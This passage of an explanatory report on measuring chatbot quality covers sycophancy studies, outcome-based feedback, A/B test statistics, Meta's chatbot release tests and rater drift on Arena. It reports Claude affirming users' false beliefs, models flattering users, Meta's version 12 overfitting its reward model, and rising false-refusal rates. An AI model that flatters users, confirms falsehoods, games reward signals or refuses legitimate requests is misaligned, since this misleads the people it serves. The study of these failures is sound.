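The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Most often, Claude agreed emphatically with something false that the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement in the next message. Claude seldom introduced the false belief itself.

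To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher thumbs-up share than average. This was true across subjects, so the pattern isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But users didn't see a better answer for comparison, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The data therefore show that users didn't mind the distortion or didn't notice it, but not whether they would have chosen it over an honest reply.

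The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These conversations had a much lower thumbs-up share than average. Other users adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships, but their conversations had a higher thumbs-up share than average.

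The researchers compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users over time, so their results don't show that ratings fall once people live with the consequences. They also identified regretted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, which makes low ratings almost inevitable. The users with false beliefs are more informative. Most of them still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to complain and might have given the same thumbs-up if asked again later.

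In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs of false beliefs and 0.018% showed signs of regretted actions. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

A reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rather than on thumbs ratings alone, did somewhat better. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers had little effect on how likely the chosen answer was to take over. The reward model hadn't learned users' apparent preference for such answers, but it didn't reliably filter them out either.

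### What a year of rated conversations can show

The study's section on trends uses the same rated conversations because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise shows that the conversations people chose to rate had changed, but not whether distortion became more common among all conversations with Claude.

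Personal subjects became more common in the ratings, but distortion potential also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. Signs that users were vulnerable also increased. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

The researchers also suggest that better models draw fewer complaints about basic failures, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. This effect may be small. Suppose the number of thumbs-up stayed the same while a drop in complaints about basic failures raised the thumbs-up share from 76% to 84%. The total number of ratings would then fall by about a tenth, which would raise a distortion rate of 4% to only 4.4%.

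The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months. A change caused by the new models alone should have appeared as soon as people began using them. Running the classifier on a random sample of all conversations every month would give a much better answer. A company can keep the monthly counts after it deletes the conversations.

### Experiments with flattering and critical answers

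An experiment can show what similar people think of a different answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the poster in each dispute, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum users. One experiment also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a human had written it.

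In the third experiment, people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
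| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattery raised the quality ratings by 9–15%. It also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute; 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

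Many users didn't recognise the flattery, and they often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is because the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and instead approved of them in neutral, academic language. For example, one user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

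In the live conversations, however, the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, and the flattering model to treat them as justified and morally acceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some of the difference in ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the disputes discussed in the live conversations, so some participants may have been right to think they were not at fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm to people's judgement because outsiders had already considered them.

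Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, partly filled this gap by including an ordinary assistant. They tested GPT-5.4-mini in four versions: one with no instructions, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

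Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction, 0.52 lower for trust and 0.78 lower for respect. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in offline tests. A company should therefore expect lower ratings if it makes a typical model more candid, and might not get higher ones by making it more flattering.

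Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or a cooler tone that came with it. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. In a second study, another 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by 0.34 points out of 5 with the objective version and 0.29 with the ordinary one. Final quality didn't differ significantly between any of the versions.

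### A writing assistant that improved the work and lost approval

Ratings can also fall because better help takes more effort. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied 297 office workers who each wrote two briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 used a version that asked about their reader, goal and structure before drafting anything. The other 144 could start straight away. Everyone wrote the second brief without the extra questions.

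The researchers removed the formatting from the briefs, and GPT-5.4 then graded them from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. The extra questions raised the first brief's average score by 0.09 points (0.29 standard deviations), a small effect. But the workers who answered those questions rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control.

Human raters saw a larger improvement, 0.44 points, in a random sample of 52 first briefs. They read the briefs with the formatting left in, and the extra questions had led to more headings, so some of that difference may come from appearance.

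The workers' lower ratings may have been reasonable. The extra questions raised the average time for the first brief from 16 to 28 minutes, and someone with a deadline might not think a slightly better brief was worth the extra 12 minutes. But the workers gave their ratings before the later benefits appeared. Their second briefs were also slightly better than the other group's, by 0.07 points, and took no longer. Three days later, 65% of those who replied could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group.

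### Learning what happened afterwards

The most direct remedy is to ask the same people twice, once after the response and again about a week later. The team should compare ratings only from people who answered both times, so that a difference reflects second thoughts rather than a change in who replied. Fewer people will reply the second time. In the Microsoft study, only about half of the participants came back after three days, even with a chance of a £30 reward. If people who received bad advice are less likely to reply, the later score will be too high.

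A later survey also fails when the user never learns the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) describes a way to simulate the outcome. After a real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product, a model simulates whether the product meets the buyer's needs. The person or model giving feedback sees this result before rating the conversation, so the rating rewards good advice. An earlier rating would reward the chatbot for raising the buyer's hopes.

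Suppose one chatbot promises every buyer that a laptop will run their favourite game. Of 100 buyers, 95 are pleased on the day, but 30 of them later find that the game won't run, leaving 65 pleased. Another chatbot says it isn't sure and tells people to check first. Of its 100 buyers, 80 are pleased on the day and 78 are still pleased a week later. The first chatbot therefore gets better immediate ratings but worse later ones.

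The method depends on an accurate simulation. Software can check a laptop's specifications much more easily than it can predict how a girlfriend will respond to an apology. Even a real outcome gives incomplete information, because a buyer who is happy with the laptop may not know that a cheaper one would have met their needs. *RLHS* therefore includes a version in which the evaluator has all the relevant information.

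For some tasks, a team can measure the result without asking the user's opinion, by running the code or having someone else grade the brief. For the cover letter, the natural measure is whether the applicant gets an interview, but that also depends on the employer and the other candidates. If 10% of applicants normally get an interview and better advice would raise this to 11%, the team would need about 15,000 applicants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

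Expert review takes longer per response but doesn't require outcome data. The experts should read a random sample without seeing users' ratings, which could influence them. If users rate 1% of responses, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten rated ones. The team therefore needs a second random sample, taken only from responses with a thumbs-up, to learn how often experts consider those responses bad.

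Neither sample will contain many rare harms. At the rate in the Claude study, 1,000 random conversations would usually contain at most one with severe reality distortion potential. To track rare harms, the team can run a harm classifier on a much larger random sample and use the result as a guardrail metric beside approval. Suppose a new release raises the thumbs-up share from 79% to 82%, and the share of conversations the classifier flags rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. With 100,000 conversations in each sample, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.1 points in the flagged share, so the team should investigate before treating the higher approval as an improvement.

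It should also compare the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged and unflagged conversations. If users prefer the flagged ones, as they seemed to in the Claude data, changes that raise approval may also raise the harm rate. Experts still need to read some unflagged conversations, because the classifier will miss some harms.

### The objection that this is paternalistic

Using outcome measures, experts or classifiers means judging responses by someone else's standard as well as the user's. Critics can fairly call this paternalistic, because adults know what they want from a conversation, and a company that marks down answers its users liked replaces their preferences with its own.

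*Who's in Charge?* gives this objection some support. The researchers hold that values are personal and that people have to discover them for themselves. By that reasoning, an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering that person, even if it means well. They also accept that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. Yet their scale gives a moderate score for action distortion potential to users who regularly ask "what should I do". Some of those users may just want help with a decision, and their thumbs-up may be justified.

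How much agreement is too much also depends on what people want the AI to be. Simanaitis (2026) reports that Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised "social calibration" in a letter to *Science* about the flattery experiments. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right human comparison depends on the AI's role. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute. A close friend might take the user's side more or less often than a stranger would, and someone who has had a terrible day may want the AI to respond as a friend.

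The main reply to the objection is that users' ratings show which answers they prefer as they understand them. People who called a flattering model objective thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so their high ratings don't show that they wanted flattery. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A company that discounts a thumbs-up for a comforting falsehood may be following a preference the user would state if asked.

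That reply would be stronger if people rejected flattery once they knew about it. Cheng and colleagues think people might, but they collected the ratings before telling participants in the live conversations how they had instructed the model. In a better test, researchers would explain both versions at the start and let people choose. If most still chose the flattering one for emotional support, a company would have much less reason to count that choice as an error.

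The case for judging answers by something other than users' approval is strongest when an answer is false or someone is in danger. A person who believes in an imaginary plot can't give an informed rating of the chatbot that confirmed it. For tone and personal decisions, a company could ask users whether they want encouragement or criticism, and later ask whether they got the help they wanted. The chatbot can then encourage a job applicant who asks for encouragement, but it should still point out the mistake if the cover letter names the wrong employer.

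## Comparing a new release with the old one

Suppose a company has retrained its chatbot to be more candid about weak cover letters. Before releasing the new version to everyone, the company wants to know how users react to it and whether it has become worse at anything else. The team can learn both from an A/B test if they measure the right things and wait for enough data.

### Setting up the test

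The team first freezes both releases so that nobody changes the model, the system prompt or the app in only one group during the test. It also has to decide exactly what to compare, such as the model alone or the model together with changes to the app. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests edits while programmers type. When the developers tested the new model alone, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the old models. When they tested it together with four changes to the editor, users dismissed 10% fewer. One of those changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, cut dismissals by 22% when the model stayed the same. A team that ran only one of these tests could easily have credited or blamed the model for an effect of the editor.

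If something has to change during the test, it should change for both groups at once. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui et al., 2026) reports a 54-day test of a new feature in a Google tool that turns written descriptions into app screens. Partway through, Google replaced the underlying model for everyone. Among users without the new feature, thumbs-down ratings then fell 37%, from 0.27 to 0.17 per thousand screens. The difference between users with and without the feature was only 15% over the whole test. If Google had compared the feature's results after the upgrade with the old tool's results from before the upgrade, the feature would have looked far better than it was.

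Next, software assigns users at random to the two releases and keeps each person on the same one throughout. Google gave each release 1% of users for the first four days, then 10%. Starting small limits the damage if the new release is broken.

The team should also check that the groups are the size it planned. With 100,000 users and a planned even split, chance would produce a division as uneven as 50,600 to 49,400 in fewer than one test in 5,000. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wikimedia test of a donation box with rounded corners, which appeared to have an effect of −15%. An outside statistician noticed that a bug had made the new version's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%. A chatbot test might also end up with uneven groups if the new release crashed in long conversations and the log lost them, and the hardest tasks would then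 be missing from one group.

Randomly assigning users to releases doesn't remove selection bias in the ratings, because a more candid release may irritate people into rating more of the answers they dislike. The team should therefore compare how often the two groups rate answers, and be wary of the thumbs-up share if those rates differ.

Finally, the team analyses the results by user, because it assigned users, not responses, to the releases. The Copilot developers, for example, calculated most of their metrics for each user before averaging them.

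### How many ratings the test needs

The number of ratings depends on the smallest change the team wants to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a thumb, the usual rule is

n per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the thumbs-up share and *d* is the change. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the releases are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size *d*.

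To detect a fall from 90% to 89%, the team needs 16 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.01², or 14,400 ratings per group. If users rate 1% of responses, that means 1.44 million responses per group. A chatbot that gives a million responses a day, with a tenth of its users in each group, would need just over two weeks. Detecting a fall of half a point would take four times as long.

The rule also assumes that ratings are independent. If each user gave two ratings with a correlation of 0.2, the test would need 20% more ratings.

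Rare behaviours require much larger samples. For example, to detect a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% in the share of conversations where the chatbot confirms a dangerous delusion, the team needs about 440,000 conversations per group, with *p* set halfway between the two rates. A classifier can label them all without user ratings, but if it also mistakenly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, the team needs about 840,000 per group.

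Even at Google's scale, Zhang and colleagues had too few ratings to tell whether a new feature changed the rate of thumbs-down. Each of their groups received about 2.2 million screens, but users left only 6,112 ratings in all. The group with the new feature gave 14.6% fewer thumbs-down per thousand screens, with a 95% interval from 32.8% fewer to 3.5% more. By the rule above, detecting a difference of that size takes about 3.5 million screens per group. The software timed every task, so the same test had enough data to show that tasks finished slightly more slowly.

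A small test can also exaggerate the size of a change. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published finding, based on 919 visits to a website, that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%. They ran three tests of their own, each with about two to three million users, and estimated increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. With 919 visits, clicks had to appear to rise by about half for the increase to be significant. Similarly, with 500 ratings per group, a 90% thumbs-up share has to appear to change by almost four points for the change to be significant. If the real change is one point, any significant result will greatly overstate its size.

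A lack of complaints from a small sample does not show that a release is safe. Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the heaviest users of Copilot's suggestions during an internal test of the new version. Of the 25 who replied, three thought the suggestions had improved and none thought they had got worse. Even if those 25 were typical, as many as 11% of users could have noticed a decline.

### Judging several metrics at once

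Before the test, the team writes down which metric it wants to improve and which are guardrails. For the candid chatbot, the target might be the share of seriously flawed cover letters that it approves, with the false refusal rate and the thumbs-up share as guardrails. If the team picks its target afterwards, it will usually find some metric that appears to have improved. With twelve independent metrics and two identical releases, the probability that at least one metric shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

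A common remedy for false positives when testing many metrics is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of metrics. Copilot's developers reported twelve metrics, so each needed a p-value below 0.42%. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the releases are equal. The 10% drop in dismissals had a p-value of 4.5%, which passes the ordinary test but not the corrected one. Suggestions appeared 11% faster, and that result passed both tests.

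The developers also ran live tests on 24 candidate models, and they published results from the same tests they used to choose the winners. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that this can inflate the reported effects. Similarly, if ten equally good models are ranked on a leaderboard, the top model's score is too high because chance put it first. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen model again on new users.

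Guardrails need a different correction, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) of Spotify show in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. If one improved metric is enough for a launch, every extra metric adds another chance to launch by luck. But if a release has to pass every guardrail, adding more doesn't make it easier for a harmful release to get through, though it does make a harmless one more likely to fail by bad luck. If a harmless release has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% requires a chance of about 96% for each guardrail, which takes nearly twice as much data.

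Whether a release passes also depends on the test used. Suppose the thumbs-up share falls from 90% to 89.5%, with 14,400 ratings in each group. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.2 to +0.2 points, so the fall isn't significant, but it could still be larger than a point. Schultzberg and colleagues use a non-inferiority test, in which the team decides in advance on the largest fall it would accept and the release passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With a limit of one point, this release fails because the interval includes falls of up to 1.2 points.

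### Looking at the results early

Most teams want to check the results every day. If they stop as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, they will raise far more false alarms, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to cross that threshold. Two identical releases checked daily for two weeks would seem different in about 22% of tests. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that continuous checking over 10,000 samples more than doubles the intended error rate. If checking continued indefinitely, every test of identical releases would eventually show a "significant" difference.

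One remedy is to plan a few looks at the data in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. With two equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 2.9% at each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) calls such restrictions typically infeasible in online experiments. That may be true for a platform where thousands of people run their own tests, but a team with one important release should be able to agree to look after one week and again after two.

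Alternatively, a team can use a p-value that stays valid however often they check it. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), researchers simulated a survey with no real effects and checked it after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave far too many false positives, while "anytime-valid" ones kept the false positive rate below 5%. However, anytime-valid p-values require stronger evidence at any given check, so a team will usually need longer to confirm a small effect.

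It makes sense to check guardrails for serious harm continuously, since nobody should wait two weeks to withdraw a dangerous release. The Copilot developers stopped four of their 24 tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions. Stopping early only for harm can lead a company to reject a good release, but it can't make a bad release more likely to pass.

### Effects that fade or grow

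An early result can also be real but temporary. Nine days into Google's test, users with the new feature seemed to be asking for more corrections than users without it. By the end of the test, a language model had found correction requests in 38.05% of conversations from users with the feature and 37.91% of those from users without it. The early rise may have been chance, or users may have needed time to get used to the feature.

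*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways in which users' reactions change over time. A novelty effect shrinks as the appeal of something new wears off, and a primacy effect grows as people learn to use it. In one example, Microsoft tested replacing the Outlook.com button on msn.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking because they expected to reach Outlook.com, until they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the test halfway.

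A chatbot that starts to flatter people might please them for a week and then irritate them, while a more candid one might irritate them at first and please them later. The team can look for such changes by plotting the difference between the groups by day, and also by the number of days each person has used the new release. The second plot can mislead, because the people who have used the release on many days are also the most loyal users.

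Adding a third group that uses the old release for the first week and the new one in the second gives a better answer. For example, in the second week, the thumbs-up share might be two points higher than the old release's among people who have just switched, but only half a point higher among people who switched a week earlier. Both groups are using the same release in the same week, so the 1.5-point difference comes from familiarity with it. Without a third group, the team can compare the difference between releases in the first week with the difference in the second, as Sadeghi and colleagues propose. This is easier to arrange, but a holiday that affects one release's users more than the other's can look like a novelty effect.

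If the effect is still changing when the test is due to end, the team should extend the test. The test should also run for whole weeks, because people ask for different things at weekends.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbot characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of release tests at Meta. It covers fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. For each version, the developers collected recent conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two responses, trained a reward model on those choices, and used the reward model to train the new version. They then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually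 with 10% of traffic in each group.

The tests used two main metrics. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

Depth can mislead because the release can change who counts as active. Suppose 500 people in the control group send 20 messages each. In the group with the new version, 500 people also send 20 each, and another 100, who would have sent none with the old version, send two each. Average depth falls from 20 to 17, although nobody is chatting less. Reading depth together with breadth reduces this risk.

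In the table, the reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the model rated the new version's response above the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (could be chance) | +3.5% (could be chance) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (could be chance) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
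| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (could be chance) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (could be chance) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Each metric rose in seven versions, but both rose in only six, and both increases were statistically significant in only four. Some of the gains came from image generation rather than better conversation. Adding it in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only baseline.

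Only a direct test of version 15 against version 7 could measure the total gain in breadth. Multiplying the eight results gives a gain of about 21%, but each test covered different users in a different week, and some of the gains may have faded.

Meta also tracked how the models behaved, mostly by having a language model grade their responses to selected prompts. These measurements were separate from the A/B tests.

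| Behaviour | First figure | Later figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals, internal prompts | 19.6% (version 1) | 29.0% (version 5) | 14.6% (version 15) |
| False refusals, user prompts | 48.8% (version 9) | 14.9% (version 14) | 20.4% (version 15) |
| Preachy tone | 26.9% (version 3) | 15.9% (version 5) | 18.6% (version 6) |
| Instruction violations | 26.6% (version 2) | 22.2% (version 5) | 5.8% (version 8) |

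All four rates ended lower than they began, but the size of some improvements is unclear. In the main text, false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, while the much higher figures in the table come from the appendix. On a broader set of prompts, instruction violations fell only to about 16%. The appendix data on preachy tone and instruction violations also stop before the versions with the largest gains in engagement.

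### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 looked like the best yet on user traffic, where the reward model scored it higher than version 11 on 70.7% of prompts. On internal traffic, from Meta's staff and annotators, it scored higher on only 43.7% of prompts. In the live test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained the chat model too hard against the reward model. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on. As training pushes the chat model towards higher scores, the chat model starts to produce unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. Further training reinforces those responses, so the score keeps rising after users have stopped benefiting.

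Meta then decided that developers would aim for a win rate of about 60%, keep it below 65%, and treat a large difference between user and internal traffic as a warning.

The paper's figures support the warning better than the 65% ceiling. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, and were two of the most successful releases. (According to the main text, versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but the appendix lists 68.1% for version 14.) Version 12 stood out because its two win rates were 27 points apart, compared with 11 for version 14 and less for the others. Still, one failure is very little evidence for choosing any threshold. It is safer to run a live test even when a release scores very well on the reward model.

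### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Predicted thumbs-up and continuation agreed well with the main reward model when Meta compared versions. Yet Nie and colleagues decided against using them as direct targets for reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

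- **Late thumbs:** Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained on those thumbs would learn to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant.
- **Flattering endings:** Thumbs-up were common at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the predictor rewarded flattery.
- **Uneven ratios between tasks:** The balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could do well by recognising the task without judging the response.
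- **Earlier mood:** Predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed before the response.

Meta used the predictions for thumbs-up and continuation only as additional scores when choosing which responses to include in its training examples.

An A/B test reduces these biases but doesn't remove them all. Random assignment gives both releases similar tasks and similarly cheerful users, at least at the start. It doesn't correct for users rating late in a conversation or being swayed by a flattering ending, because those effects depend on how each release behaves. A new version that asks more clarifying questions may receive fewer thumbs-up per response even if its final answers are better, and one with warmer goodbyes may receive more.

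### Engagement is not alignment

Engagement measures how often people come back and how much they chat. A person may do both because a character is good company, because it flatters them, or because they find it hard to stop. If a chatbot's first reply identifies the serious fault in a cover letter, the applicant may thank it and leave. A vaguer chatbot could keep the same applicant busy for an hour and score much higher on conversation depth.

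Meta's figures show that engagement can rise while behaviour gets worse. In the test of version 15, engagement depth rose by 5%, but false refusals on user prompts also rose, from 14.9% to 20.4%. Before the launch, annotators slightly preferred version 5 to version 4, although false refusals on internal prompts had risen from 17% to 29%.

Engagement and alignment can also improve together. Version 14 raised both engagement metrics and refused fewer legitimate requests. Instruction violations fell sharply before the launch while annotators were choosing the more engaging responses, and Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the two goals need not conflict. But the annotators were also marking violations and rewriting bad responses, so the improvement didn't come from pursuing engagement alone.

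A well-run A/B test can therefore show that a release increased engagement without showing whether the increase was desirable. The good A/B results for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and for the Meta chatbot trained to earn hearts had the same limitation. To check whether the increase is desirable, the team testing the candid chatbot can take a random sample of conversations from each of the same two groups and have reviewers look for false claims, flattery and needless refusals, without knowing which release they are reading. The team can treat bad results as grounds for stopping the launch.

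## Tracking a metric over months when the raters change

An A/B test compares two releases in the same weeks, so a change in users' mood or habits affects both. A chart that covers a whole year doesn't control for such changes. If users reject 12% of responses in January and 16% in June, the rise could come from a change in the model, the users, or something else.

| What may have changed | How to check |
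|---|---|
| Raters' standards | Have people judge a model or a set of answers that stayed the same |
| The user base | Compare the same users over time, and new users with earlier new users |
| Tasks | Recalculate each month's score with a fixed mix of tasks |
| The interface | Look for a jump on the date of each change, or keep the old layout for a random group |
| The classifier | Run the current classifier on stored conversations from earlier months |
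| Serving (the hardware and software that run the model) | Send the same prompts to the live service every day, and compare scores by server and app version |
| The model or its instructions | Check the version records, and rerun a fixed set of prompts |

The shape of a change in the metric helps narrow down the possible causes. A new button or classifier usually causes a jump on one date, while raters' standards and the user base tend to change gradually. A serving fault often affects some users badly and others not at all.

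### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The most detailed evidence on raters' standards comes from Chen and colleagues' study of Arena. They analysed 1,260,967 blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, comparing pairs of models that did not change. The models were either dated versions that companies had promised not to alter or models with downloadable weights. The study excluded 23 model names, such as "gemini-pro", because they could later refer to a newer model.

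Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But the models improved so much over that period that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. If voters had kept the same standard, the share of "both are bad" votes should have fallen sharply.

Voters became harsher, but the overall rate did not show it because stronger models had arrived. Similarly, a shift towards coding requests can hide an improvement in a chatbot.

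Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with a fixed-effects model, which gives every pair its own baseline and estimates one monthly change for all of them:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's baseline + *β* × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so *β* depends only on how verdicts on the same pair changed. The estimate of *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The average rate was 17.1%.

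The direction of this trend is more certain than its size. Chen and colleagues convert it to about 21 points a year, but their month-by-month estimates rise by 17.8 points in 15 months, or about 14 a year. Even that smaller rise includes a jump in the last week of the data, when the site's traffic surged. Half the votes came from pairs that Arena showed for about two months or less, so the long-term trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the increase was 1.10 points a month.

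Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, but there were few votes then, on a small set of early models, and 92% of the votes in the study date from 2024.

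### Other explanations for the rise

To find out whether something other than the voters' standards had changed, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on different parts of the data.

| Possible cause | Votes or comparison used | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Changes in serving | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
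| A new interface | Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Each voter compared with themselves | 1.90 |
| Different voters seeing different models | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The last two rows show that an influx of stricter people can't explain the whole rise. A few of these "voters" may be offices that share a network address. New voters also became stricter. With each month, new voters' first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" than that of the previous month's new voters. They can't have learned that standard by voting on Arena, so they probably brought it from using other AI products.

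Voters' standards seem to rise slowly. Voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model than right after seeing a weak one, which suggests their expectations depend on long experience rather than the last answer they read.

The values in the first three rows are all below 1.71, so harder prompts, changes in serving or a new interface may account for some of the rise. Those rows also cover different models and months, which could explain the gap. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable answer length, so even a fixed version may not give users the same answers from month to month.

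A change in prompts is the hardest cause to rule out because the log doesn't contain their text. The recorded features, such as language and difficulty tags, explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. If hidden differences between prompts matter as much as the recorded ones, a complete record would have to explain about 23% of that variation for prompts to account for the whole rise. That seems unlikely, but checking would require the text.

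The result also may not fully apply to ordinary users. People who visit a site to compare models probably follow new releases more closely than ordinary users do, so their standards may rise faster. The data end in August 2024, and standards could have risen faster or slower since.

### Subtracting the drift with a frozen reference

If raters become harsher on every model at about the same rate, a team can measure that drift on a frozen reference and subtract it from other models' scores. A frozen reference is a model or set of answers that the team keeps unchanged and has people judge repeatedly. Correcting scores this way is called re-anchoring.

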